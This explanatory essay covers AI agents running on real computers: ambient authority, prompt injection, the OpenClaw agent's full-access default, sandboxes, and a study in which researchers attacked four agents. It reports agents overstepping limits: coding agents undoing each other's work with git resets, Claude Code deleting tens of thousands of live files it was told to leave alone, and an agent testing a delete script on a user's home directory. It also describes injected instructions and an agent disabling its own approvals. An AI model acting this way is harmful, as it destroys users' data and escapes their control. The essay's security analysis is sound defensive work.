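# Capability and control when AI agents get access to a real machine

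## What an agent can do on a real machine, and with whose permissions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, seeing the result and then choosing again. Many agents now run on ordinary computers, where they read and write files, run terminal commands, browse the web and operate desktop programs. This access makes them more useful, but in most set-ups it also lets them do anything the owner's account permits, which is far more than any one task needs. Engineers who want to keep agents useful while limiting their permissions have borrowed much of their vocabulary from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s, when the usual worry was several people sharing one machine.

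### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle of a typical agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A program on the user's computer, called the harness, puts the user's request into a prompt with a list of available tools and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which is either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

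The model only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program running under somebody's account, turns that text into actions. Any hard limit on what the agent does therefore has to apply to the harness, the programs it starts, or the services they contact.

An agent chooses its actions as it works rather than following a sequence written beforehand. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, gives the example of a user asking the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, look for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again, using what it finds at each step to decide the next one.

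### Files, terminal, browser, desktop

File access lets an agent search a whole project and make consistent changes across many files, whereas a chatbot sees only what the user pastes in. The changes also remain after the conversation ends.

Terminal access also lets an agent run programs through a shell, which is a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. Bolin lists the main inputs of Codex's shell tool as a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The command can be any program on the machine, including one the agent has just written. A shell can therefore do most of what a file tool does, and it can also download software, query a database, administer a cloud service or start a browser controlled by a script. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This range makes a shell the most general of the four. Someone who gives an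 agent a calendar tool can list everything the tool does, but can't do the same for a shell, because it can do whatever the machine's programs can do under that account.

A browser adds access to websites, most importantly those where the user is already logged in. Many of these have no interface for other programs, so the agent can reach them only through a browser. With desktop access, the agent receives pictures of the screen and sends back mouse movements and keystrokes, so it can operate any program that a person could. That usually includes a terminal, so denying the agent a shell while granting it the desktop may restrict it very little.

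Clicks and keystrokes are also hard to regulate. The same click may open a photograph or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that it makes no sense to write security rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes. It cites ceLLMate, a browser system that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, where the meaning of an action is easier to read.

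### What broad access can buy

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and the project had a steady run of crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he had agents translate the whole program into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published that July, is his account of the work.

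The original code was 535,496 lines long without comments. Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand pieces of work to many copies of a model, in this case a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies ran at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the Rust code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. None of the first full draft worked. A later compilation produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as their to-do list. They then ran Bun's own test suite and repaired what failed. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all platforms and Sumner merged the new code.

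He puts the cost at around $165,000 at list prices and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He also reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before and broke in the translation), all since fixed. The terminal made this possible by letting the agents compile, run tests and read the errors themselves. A person copying error messages to and from a chatbot could not have kept up with 64 agents.

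Sumner may be biased, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His figure of a year of human labour is also only an estimate, since nobody tried doing the work by hand. Willison (2026), a software developer, independently checked the claim that Anthropic already ships the Rust version inside Claude Code. He searched his own installation and found a Bun version number higher than any official release at the time. This supports the claim about shipping but doesn't test the cost or the saving. Unlike many projects, Bun also had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a language that the translation did not affect.

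The agents' account also had permission to run commands that they did not need for translating files. Two minutes into the main translation run, one agent ran `git stash`, which set aside all unfinished changes in a shared folder. Another agent restored them, and then came a `git reset` of the kind that discards unfinished changes. The agents were undoing one another's work. Sumner had their instructions rewritten to forbid these commands, but the account could still run them. Later, when some tests threatened to exhaust the machine's resources, he wrote that this "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The limits he lists do not cover disk space, and the machine still ran out of it and crashed several times.

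### Whose authority the agent uses

An operating system decides what a process (a running program) may do mainly based on the user account it runs under. When the process tries to open a file, the system checks the account against the file's permissions and allows or refuses the request. In the terms of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the account is the principal, the entity to which the system grants permissions and which it holds accountable for their use.

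A program that a user starts inherits the user's identity, and so does every program that it starts in turn. This is useful because a text editor needs to open its owner's documents, and the system has no way to predict which ones. But programs inherit this identity regardless of their purpose. When a harness runs a command that deletes a folder, the system treats this as the owner's account deleting the owner's folder. Authority that applies automatically to everything a program does, because of the account it runs under, is called ambient authority.

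A remote service cannot detect which local account a process belongs to, so it requires a credential, which is a password, key, cookie or token that proves its holder may act. A cookie is a short text that a website gives the browser at login and that the browser attaches to every later request. Programs use tokens for the same purpose, often storing them in settings files. An agent that operates the logged-in browser sends the owner's cookies with each request, and an agent with a shell can use any token it can read. The service will treat the agent as the owner unless the credential was issued with narrower rights. Account-level authority is everything that an operating-system account, login or token permits, regardless of the agent's task.

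Two of the eight design principles in the 1975 paper apply directly to the problem. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the authority its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error, so it is useful even when there is no attacker. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object, not just the first. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies both principles to agents. In its design, an agent created for one task and discarded afterwards starts with no personal data, and a gatekeeper checks each request for such data before releasing any.

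### Confused deputies and injected instructions

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a kind of accident that ambient authority causes, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

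A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority leads into misusing its own. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. The compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the customer's account, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was a capability, called a capability token here, which is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants a stated use of it. The customer hands over a token for the output file, and since the customer cannot supply one for the billing file, the accident cannot happen. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, shows the same fix on an ordinary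 Unix system, where a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only the open file.

Agents are open to a version of this in which the misleading input is a sentence. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model receives the user's request, the text of a web page and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which parts express the user's wishes. If a page contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out. Willison had earlier named this weakness prompt injection. He separates it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker doesn't want it to say. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker doesn't need access to the machine, only a way to put text where the agent will read it, and emailing the owner may be enough.

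Filtering out all instructions from outside would break the agent, since it learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues give another harmless case, in which an agent asked to summarise one entry in a bug tracker finds that the entry depends on a second one and reads that as well. The outside text changes the agent's task in a way that helps the user.

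An attacker can steal data this way when an agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, it takes in content that a stranger may have written, and it can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. An agent with a shell and an open network connection has all three from the start. An agent that lacks one of them can still do harm, though. For example, it can delete a folder by mistake, without an attacker or any connection to the outside.

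### Permitted, needed and excess

An agent's excess authority is the set of operations that its account permits but its task does not need.

Suppose a piano tuner keeps invoices, letters and photographs in three folders on her laptop, and her mail program is logged in. Roughly counted, her account permits twelve operations: reading, writing and deleting in each folder, and reading, sending and deleting mail. She asks an agent to write to her accountant with the total of this quarter's invoices. At first the task seems to need three operations, which leaves an excess of nine. Then the agent finds that one invoice is missing from the folder and exists only as an attachment in her mailbox. The task now needs four operations, which leaves an excess of eight.

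| | Read | Write or send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | needed | excess | excess |
| Letters | excess | needed | excess |
| Photographs | excess | excess | excess |
| Mail | needed, once the invoice turns out to be missing | needed | excess |

The number of excess operations is a poor measure of risk, since deleting the invoices would hurt her far more than reading the photographs. Removing every excess operation would still not make her safe, because the four needed operations already contain the whole trifecta of private invoices, a mailbox full of other people's messages, and the power to send mail. Part of the problem is that the operations are defined too broadly. "Send mail" covers any message to any address, while the task requires only one message to one address. How much least privilege achieves depends on how finely the system can divide permissions.

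### Why something has to decide during the run

The difficulty with agents, as against ordinary programs, comes down to a short argument.

1. Agents are most useful on open-ended tasks, where the user states a goal and leaves the steps to the agent.
2. For an open-ended task nobody knows N in advance, because the later steps depend on what the earlier ones turn up.
3. A grant fixed before the run will therefore be too wide, too narrow, or both.
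4. So if the agent is to finish the task without a large excess, something must decide during the run what it may do next. That can be a person, a model or a rule.

The first step matches how the makers present their products, since Anthropic tells users that they need not say which files to read or which commands to run. For the second, Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app has a more or less fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code, whereas an agent has only a request in plain language. Their example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and touch nothing else in the account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different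 permissions, and working them out is risky because it has already read text that strangers may have written. Wiping its memory first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect fixed, hand-written policies to become inadequate quickly as an agent's plans change.

When no one knows in advance which permissions a task will need, a fixed set will match them only by luck. The set may be too broad, as with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs with its owner's full access. It may also be too narrow, so that the agent stops when it can't find a document it needs, such as a piano tuner's invoice.

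Each of the three deciders in the last step has a drawback. An approval prompt, which asks a person to allow an action before the agent performs it, takes up the attention that the agent was supposed to save. A model can answer faster, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a checker is right 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the one per cent of cases it gets wrong. A rule gives the same answer every time, but somebody has to write it, often before seeing the task.

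The argument does not hold for routine work, and plenty of useful work is routine. If an agent runs the same tests every night and posts the result to the same page, N is known after the first week and a fixed grant is enough. Even open-ended jobs have routine parts. The Bun port as a whole was open-ended, but after the `git` accident Sumner could state in a line or two which `git` commands a translating agent needed, and a system could have enforced that rule.

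The argument would also fail if every action could be undone, since the only harm from a wide grant would then be the time spent reversing mistakes. Claude Code makes some actions reversible by saving a copy of each file before editing it. But Anthropic says that these copies cover only file changes and can't undo actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. No one can recall a secret once it has gone out, either. The owner can also put the agent on a rented machine that holds nothing of value, and then A can be as wide as the owner likes. This suits a programming job whose materials fit on such a machine, but it doesn't help the piano tuner, whose task involves her own invoices and mail. The argument is strongest for work like hers, where the agent is useful because of what the account can reach.

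### Gateways and sandboxes

Engineers use the word gateway for two things. An agent gateway is a process that connects messages, models and tools and determines which tool calls run; OpenClaw is built around one. An access gateway sits between an agent and a resource, such as a mail account or a database. It checks each request and may add the credential itself, so the agent never holds it. An agent gateway can block a shell command, but a command it allows runs with whatever permissions its process has. An access gateway limits what the agent can do with that resource, provided the agent has no other way to reach it.

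A sandbox is an execution environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts a process to stated files, network addresses and privileges. These limits apply regardless of the model's input or output. They come close to complete mediation for programs inside the sandbox but do not cover programs outside it. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, so third-party tools that users connect must enforce their own limits.

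A sandbox also cannot check what a permitted connection is used for. On the piano tuner's laptop, it could hide the photographs, make the invoices read-only and block every network address except her mail provider's. It could not distinguish an email to her accountant from an email to a thief, because both go to the same server. An access gateway for her mail could compare the recipient with the accountant's address. The gateway would protect her only if the agent could not bypass it by finding her mail password in a settings file, so the sandbox would need to hide that file.

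## How OpenClaw runs with its owner's full access

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It keeps running when nobody is messaging it and can start jobs on a schedule. By default, it runs commands with all the permissions of the account that started it.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote the first version of OpenClaw under the name Clawdbot. It was then called Moltbot before taking its present name, according to Cloudflare, which publishes an experimental package for running the agent on Cloudflare servers. An independent non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project, and OpenClaw's maintainers list Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among its donors and partners.

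OpenClaw grew very fast. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) dates its first commit to 24 November 2025 and reports 366,200 GitHub stars by May 2026, which made it the sixth most-starred project on the site. The United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* reports a similar count and notes that React, a popular library for building web pages, collected fewer stars in a decade. Stars are bookmarks, though, and anyone can star a project without installing it.

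### From a chat message to a command

Suppose the piano tuner installs OpenClaw on her laptop. From a customer's house, she asks it over WhatsApp how much she has invoiced this quarter.

The message goes to the gateway, a single long-running program on the laptop. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds all the chat connections and also accepts connections from the owner's other devices. By default it listens only for programs on the same machine, so a stranger's computer cannot contact it directly. A stranger can still send a chat message, so the gateway checks the sender first. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that on most channels, the gateway answers a private message from an unknown person with a pairing code and does not process the message. Groups must be on a list, and usually somebody must also mention the agent. A few workplace chat channels skip this and trust every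 member of the workspace. The tuner has approved her own number, so her message passes.

The gateway next identifies the session, or stored conversation, that the message belongs to. It checks that the request is well formed and puts it in a queue, because OpenClaw's *Agent loop* handles a session's runs one at a time. The session's label only routes the message and does not prove that the sender may read that conversation.

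The gateway then builds the prompt from the conversation, the agent's memory, descriptions of its tools and any relevant skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs. At this point, the tool policy removes any of OpenClaw's own tools that the owner has put on a deny list. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* specifies that a denial always overrides a permission. The tuner has denied nothing, so the agent's tools include `exec`, which runs shell commands.

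The model responds to this prompt by requesting a command that searches the invoices folder. The prompt usually contains warnings about suspicious instructions, but Pirch and colleagues point out that these warnings are only more text, and later text can override them.

Before running the command, the gateway decides where it should run and whether anyone has to approve it. The command can run on the laptop, in a sandbox, or on a node, which is another device the owner has paired with the gateway. By default, it runs on the laptop without approval. The operating system makes the last check, and it lets the command read the invoice files because the gateway runs under the tuner's own account.

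After the model writes its answer, the gateway delivers it to WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* warns that an agent with the message tool can, by default, also write to other conversations and chat apps. Once the gateway has accepted the sender, a default installation doesn't check what a command will do before running it.

### One trust boundary per gateway

The developers chose this arrangement deliberately. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assigns each gateway a single trust boundary, so the software treats everyone inside it as having broadly the same rights. It supports one owner or a team whose members trust one another, but not people who might attack each other through a shared gateway.

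Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. If the tuner adds her apprentice to the approved senders, the apprentice can ask the agent for the tuner's private letters. Teams can give members different roles, but the maintainers describe these as guardrails for collaboration. For hostile users, they recommend separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

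The same document lists reports that the maintainers close without action, including prompt injections that do not get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The maintainers also call the absence of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". An earlier version of the OpenClaw documentation called this setting "YOLO mode" and confirmed that it was the default.

This is a sensible way to sort bug reports. A vulnerability is a way past a limit that the software was supposed to enforce, and by default OpenClaw enforces no limit between an approved sender and the shell. It is less helpful to an owner judging her risk, because she can lose her files through behaviour that the maintainers would correctly classify as normal.

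The document tells owners to base their defences first on identity (who may talk to the agent), then on scope (where it may act and with which tools), and last on the model. The model comes last because the maintainers assume that someone can manipulate it and want to limit the damage when that happens. In their experience, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked" rather than clever attacks.

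Putting the model last fits Willison's account of prompt injection. But the identity check applies only to people who message the agent. A customer the tuner never approved can still email her, and the agent will read that email when she asks about her mail. The agent's scope is then supposed to limit the damage, but in a default installation that scope is her whole account.

### Narrower settings and their costs

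An owner can limit the assistant's access in several ways, each of which removes something the assistant could otherwise do. The broadest control is the session's permission mode. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* defines four modes, and a session with no sandbox or other settings gets the fourth.

| Mode | Files | Commands | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads inside the session's folder | None | It can look things up but not change files or run programs |
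| Guarded | Reads and writes inside the folder | Listed commands run, and a person decides on others | It has to wait for its owner when it needs an unlisted command |
| Workspace | Reads and writes inside the folder | A second model allows, refuses or asks a person | It may have to find another method after a refusal |
| Full | Whatever the account permits | Run without review | Nothing |

OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command, its folder, its environment and the contents of the files it names, and refuses to run the command if any of these change. Otherwise, if the tuner approved a script that renames her invoices and something changed the script before it ran, her approval would cover a program she never saw. OpenClaw also refuses commands it cannot tie to an approval in this way, including some harmless ones. If it cannot reach anyone to ask, it refuses by default, so a job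 scheduled for three in the morning may stop.

When the reviewing model refuses an action in workspace mode, it gives the agent a reason. The agent must then find a safer method or ask its owner, and three refusals in a row bring in a person. Routine work can run without review by the model or a person, because the separate command policy has an allowlist mode that runs listed commands and silently refuses the rest. OpenClaw's maintainers suggest this mode for jobs with a known safe set of commands. It therefore suits a nightly report better than an open-ended request, such as sorting out this quarter's accounts.

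Tool lists instead take whole tools away from one agent or from all of them. This is easy to understand but crude, because the filter checks a tool's name and not its effects. If an owner denies `write` but allows `exec`, the agent can still write files through shell commands. To prevent all writing, she must deny `exec` too, and the agent then loses the shell's harmless uses, such as searching the invoices.

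A sandbox can let the agent keep its shell while limiting what the shell can reach. For this, OpenClaw usually uses Docker, which runs programs in containers, isolated environments that share the host's operating-system kernel. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands in the container have no network connection by default and cannot write to the container's main file system. They run under an ordinary account with none of the special privileges that Linux can grant separately. The model cannot request to run a particular command on the host instead, although the owner can configure an exception.

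Many ordinary jobs fail under these limits. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that commands cannot install packages, because installation needs network access, a writable file system and administrator rights inside the container. Commands also do not inherit the host's environment variables, which often hold the keys that programs need. A skill that looks up train times on the web would need a network connection and perhaps a key. The owner can supply both, but then a manipulated command can use them too.

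The gateway also runs outside the sandbox and keeps its chat connections. If the container has no network, a command cannot upload the tuner's invoices, but an agent with the message tool can still copy an invoice into a chat. The tuner can use two more settings to confine messages to the current conversation, but then the assistant can no longer pass a note to her accountant. The maintainers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

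The owner also decides how much access a sandboxed agent has to its workspace, the folder where it normally keeps its work. By default, the sandbox hides this folder and gives the agent a separate one. A read-only setting lets the agent read the real workspace but not change it, so the tuner's agent could add up the invoices there but not correct a wrong one. With the read-write setting it could do both, but it could also damage the invoices. Owners can attach other folders, but OpenClaw blocks system folders and the places where programs commonly keep credentials.

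Cloud workers take the separation further by moving a session's coding work to a rented machine that OpenClaw discards afterwards. The worker connects back to the gateway and can call only a fixed set of functions there, using a credential that expires after ten minutes. The gateway stores the conversation and sends requests to the model provider, so the worker never needs the provider's key.

The worker holds no permanent GitHub credential, but OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model* explains that each turn of an ordinary worker session receives the gateway's shared GitHub token. Other processes under the same account on the worker can read the token, including commands that the agent left running earlier. A manipulated agent could therefore do whatever the token permits on GitHub, even though it couldn't touch the owner's laptop. OpenClaw also leaves control of the worker's outgoing network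 traffic to the company that rents out the machine, so an owner who wants to restrict that traffic has to do it through that company.

The loss is modest for programmers, since the worker starts from a code repository or an empty folder. The owner needs a worker provider and a gateway that the rented machine can reach over the internet, and a suggested set-up keeps each machine for only four hours. OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers* rules out sending an arbitrary folder from the gateway's computer, so the invoices that the tuner's task is about would stay on that computer.

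### A personal, a family and a public agent

One gateway can run several agents with different settings. The documentation gives three patterns, which the tuner could copy for herself, her family and her customers. Her personal agent has full access and no sandbox. The family agent can read files in a shared workspace, for example to tell her son when she will be home. The public agent can answer customers' questions about prices but has no access to files or a shell.

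| | Personal | Family | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its tools run | On the laptop | In a sandbox | In a sandbox |
| Workspace | Read and write | Read only | None |
| Allowed tools | No special restriction | Reading files | Chat channels and session tools |
| Other agents' conversations, by default | Can read and search all of them | Has no tool for looking | Cannot see them |

The last row depends on session tools, which let an agent list, read and search conversations and send messages into them. By default they cover the whole gateway. The family agent's allow list contains only the `read` tool, so it has no session tools. The public agent has them, but because it runs in a sandbox, it sees only its own session and any that it starts. The personal agent has no such limit, so it can read what the tuner's son asked and what every customer wrote.

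This arrangement exposes the most trusted agent to prompt injection, because it sees everything, including customers' messages. A customer could hide an instruction in an ordinary question about prices sent to the public agent, which can do little with it. But when the tuner asks her personal agent that evening to summarise the day's enquiries, that agent reads the instruction while running with her account's full access. The public agent's sandbox wouldn't protect her, because the harmful command would run outside it.

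The owner can reduce this reach by setting session visibility to `self`, which limits each agent to its current conversation, or by switching off contact between agents. The example configuration for the public agent uses a middle setting, `tree`, which covers a conversation and those it started but leaves an agent's main session less restricted. With any of these settings, the tuner gives up some or all of her evening summary. She could instead let the personal agent send the public agent a question and receive only the reply. That exposes less of the customers' text, though the reply still comes from an agent that strangers have been talking to.

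The project's trust model suggests a stricter separation, because the maintainers recommend separate gateways for hostile users and a public agent may well have some. If the tuner moves the public agent to a second gateway under another operating-system account, her personal agent loses its built-in access to the customers' conversations. She would then have to maintain two gateways and collect the enquiries some other way.

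### Why the agent must not change its own policy

All these restrictions lose their value if the agent can switch them off. An attacker who controlled the model through a prompt injection would need one extra tool call to disable approvals before running the command. The new setting would also carry over to later conversations. The agent's ordinary permissions must therefore not allow it to change its own limits.

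In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* described an already fixed flaw that could let a manipulated model with access to an owner-only tool make lasting changes to protected settings.

In the current design that tool, called `gateway`, can read the configuration and start updates and restarts, but it cannot write settings. It is still reserved for the owner, because even reading the configuration may reveal secrets. To make any other lasting change, an agent must send a request to a separate tool, which translates it into one of a set of defined operations and applies the permissions of the session that made the request. In a restricted session, a person must approve the exact change, either with a button or by typing a command that contains the request's number. Answering "yes" in the chat does not count, so the agent cannot treat an unrelated reply as consent.

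When a session has full access, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without an approval prompt, even if the session has full access only by default. Some limits on particular operations remain, but the new design benefits owners who have kept the default much less than owners who have already restricted their agents.

An agent can also get around the rule by editing OpenClaw's settings. OpenClaw keeps them in a folder under the owner's account, and a shell command running on the laptop under that account can normally edit the files directly. The maintainers tell owners to treat anyone who can modify this folder as a trusted operator, and that includes an unrestricted agent. To enforce the rule, the owner has to run the agent's commands somewhere that cannot reach the folder.

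NemoClaw, NVIDIA's hardened package of OpenClaw, puts the configuration into a container image and prevents the agent inside from changing it. Pirch and colleagues managed to manipulate the configuration of standard OpenClaw but failed to do the same with NemoClaw.

### The argument over the default

The argument for giving OpenClaw full access by default is that one person owns the machine, chooses to install the agent and already has all the authority it will use. No other user's data needs protection from the owner. The owner wants an assistant that can handle unexpected steps while she is away, and tight permissions would often stop it halfway. OpenClaw's maintainers pair this default with fairly strict checks on who can get in. They also argue that the same software can be hardened for a company, so a single owner need not accept restrictions designed for somebody else.

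The argument is strongest for an owner who gives OpenClaw a spare computer and separate accounts, and weaker for someone like the tuner, whose mailbox contains other people's messages and whose customers never agreed to the arrangement. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes by the agent, such as when one owner's agent deleted her inbox.

Pirch and colleagues object to the design by comparing it with an operating system. They liken the model to an untrusted user, and the runtime, the program around the model, to the kernel that decides which requests to carry out. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed requests that a program can make to a kernel. Skills correspond to programs, and the prompt to working memory. An operating system is designed to enforce its limits even when a user is careless or deceived.

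The paper finds that in OpenClaw and similar agents, the parts that correspond to an operating system's user programs and kernel often run at the same level of privilege. The code that reads untrusted messages also enforces the rules on files. All four agents examined also put the output of different tools into one shared prompt, so text returned by one tool can influence how the agent uses the next. An operating system, by contrast, keeps each program's memory separate. The paper suggests giving each tool call only the data it needs and labelling the rest by origin.

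To test the comparison, the researchers attacked the four agents in virtual machines, which they reset before each attempt. A monitor in the operating-system kernel recorded whether each attack had happened, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's report. The attacker was either a person allowed to message the agent or the supplier of a malicious skill, and could try each attack up to three times. All 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw with its recommended default settings. They included reading another user's conversations, collecting credentials and overwriting the agent's code. Seven of them worked against IronClaw, a version built with security as its main aim.

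Much of the disagreement is about whether these results show that OpenClaw broke its security promises. In eleven of the attacks, the attacker was allowed to message the agent, and OpenClaw's trust model gives anyone with that permission the agent's full authority. The other five used a malicious skill, and the project tells owners to treat skills as trusted code. A maintainer could therefore accept most of the results and still deny that any promise was broken. That defence does not cover OpenClaw's security audit, which was supposed to spot a dangerous programming function in skills but, the researchers found, recognised only one way of writing it.

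The trusted-code rule is also hard for owners to follow because part of the product's appeal is installing skills written by strangers. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. The ClawHavoc attackers used such skills to steal credentials.

The paper's main objection is that safety should not depend on the owner's expertise. OpenClaw has restrictive settings, but an owner has to know that they exist and how they interact. The example of the three agents supports this objection, because an owner could sandbox the public agent, deny it every dangerous tool and still leave a path from its customers to the personal agent.

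OpenClaw's maintainers have made the choice easier to inspect. One command shows which restrictions are in effect, and another looks for risky settings. The maintainers also state openly that sandboxing and approvals are off by default. Their public list held 647 security advisories on 27 August 2026, but they rightly caution that this number counts disclosures, not flaws that remain open. A project with more users and more people looking for bugs will publish more advisories.

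The experiment has limits too. It tested software from the first half of 2026 and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Most runs used a single open-weight model, Qwen3.5, although most of the IronClaw attacks also worked with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, some after rewording. The experiment did not test OpenClaw with its own strictest settings. The closest test was of NemoClaw, which runs the same agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic. NemoClaw blocked five of the 16 attacks, including those that collected credentials and overwrote the agent's code, but it still let one user read another's conversations and let an attacker send messages to people the agent had no reason to contact.

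## Files and email deleted with the user's own permissions

Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw with hostile messages and malicious skills. An agent can also do serious damage without being attacked, because the owner's account can usually delete almost all of the owner's data. Three people reported such losses in 2026. None involved a stolen credential, and all three reports rest on the owners' own online posts.

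### A cleanup that reached the original files

By early October, news sites were reporting on a Reddit post by a developer whom Claude Code addressed as Craig. He had asked the agent to make 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone.

The agent's first ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* recounts that the project's own script couldn't refresh the old mirror in place, so the agent wrote another script to delete it first.

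The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows file system entry that looks like a folder but points to another folder on the computer. Junctions are useful in a test copy because they let tests read large data files without anyone duplicating them. A program can delete a junction safely by removing only the pointer. If it opens the junction like an ordinary folder and deletes the contents, it destroys the originals. Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`. A script that deletes `mirror\prices\2019.csv` will delete the live file `live\prices\2019.csv`, even though the path it used appears to be inside the mirror.

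The agent's script had a safeguard, which two reports describe differently. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, says the script was written to avoid following symbolic links, but junctions are a different kind of pointer. The second TechRadar article says the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. In either version, the safeguard worked only if the agent had anticipated every way out of the mirror.

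The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, an average of about 539 a second. Craig wanted only 7,332 of them deleted, and the other 48,218 were live. If someone watching had needed ten seconds to notice the problem and stop the script, about 5,400 files would already have been gone. An approval prompt, which some of Claude Code's permission modes provide, would have appeared before any files were deleted. But it would have covered only the command that ran the script, so Craig would have had to read the script and know about junctions to see the danger.

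The deletion also destroyed the project's history. Git, the program most developers use to keep old versions of their files, stores them in a hidden folder called `.git`, normally inside the project. Craig lost three parts of that folder: `objects`, which holds the saved contents, `refs`, which records the latest version on each line of work, and `logs`, which records changes to `refs`. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but it holds names and checksums and doesn't hold the files' contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local Git repository is not an independent backup, since one operation can destroy both the files and their history.

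Most commenters told Craig that he should have been sending his work to GitHub, and he admitted that he hadn't been using it properly. But a copy on GitHub might have saved less than they assumed. If Git was tracking only the 7,221 files in its index, the copy would have covered about 15 per cent of the 48,218 live files lost. The true share could be higher, because that total may include many of Git's own files.

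The agent could apparently read, change and delete files in both the mirror and the live project. It needed full control of the mirror but only had to read the live files. Craig could have enforced this by running the agent under a separate Windows account with read-only permission for the live folder. Windows checks the permissions of the actual file, whatever path a program uses, so the script would have hit an error at the first live file. Craig would have had to set up the account and copy finished repairs across himself, and any test that wrote to the data through a junction would have failed. These are minor drawbacks for a task whose instructions already ruled out touching the originals.

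### A test that deleted a home directory

Sebastien Guillemot, a software developer, lost his files while an agent was building a tool to make deletion safer, as he describes in *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), a series of posts from 26 August. He had asked Claude Fable to build the tool because his agents kept filling the disk with gigabytes of leftover temporary files in `/tmp`. The tool would give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and empty it later.

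The agent proposed a script that would check whether an agent was still running before deleting its files. Guillemot replied that the script felt over-complicated. Without being asked, the agent then started an adversarial review, a deliberate search for faults in the design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the system switched first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 noticed that a deletion in `/tmp` might follow a symbolic link to data elsewhere, much as one followed the junctions on Craig's computer. It wrote a "safe" delete script meant to refuse anything outside `/tmp`. It then tested the script by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and projects.

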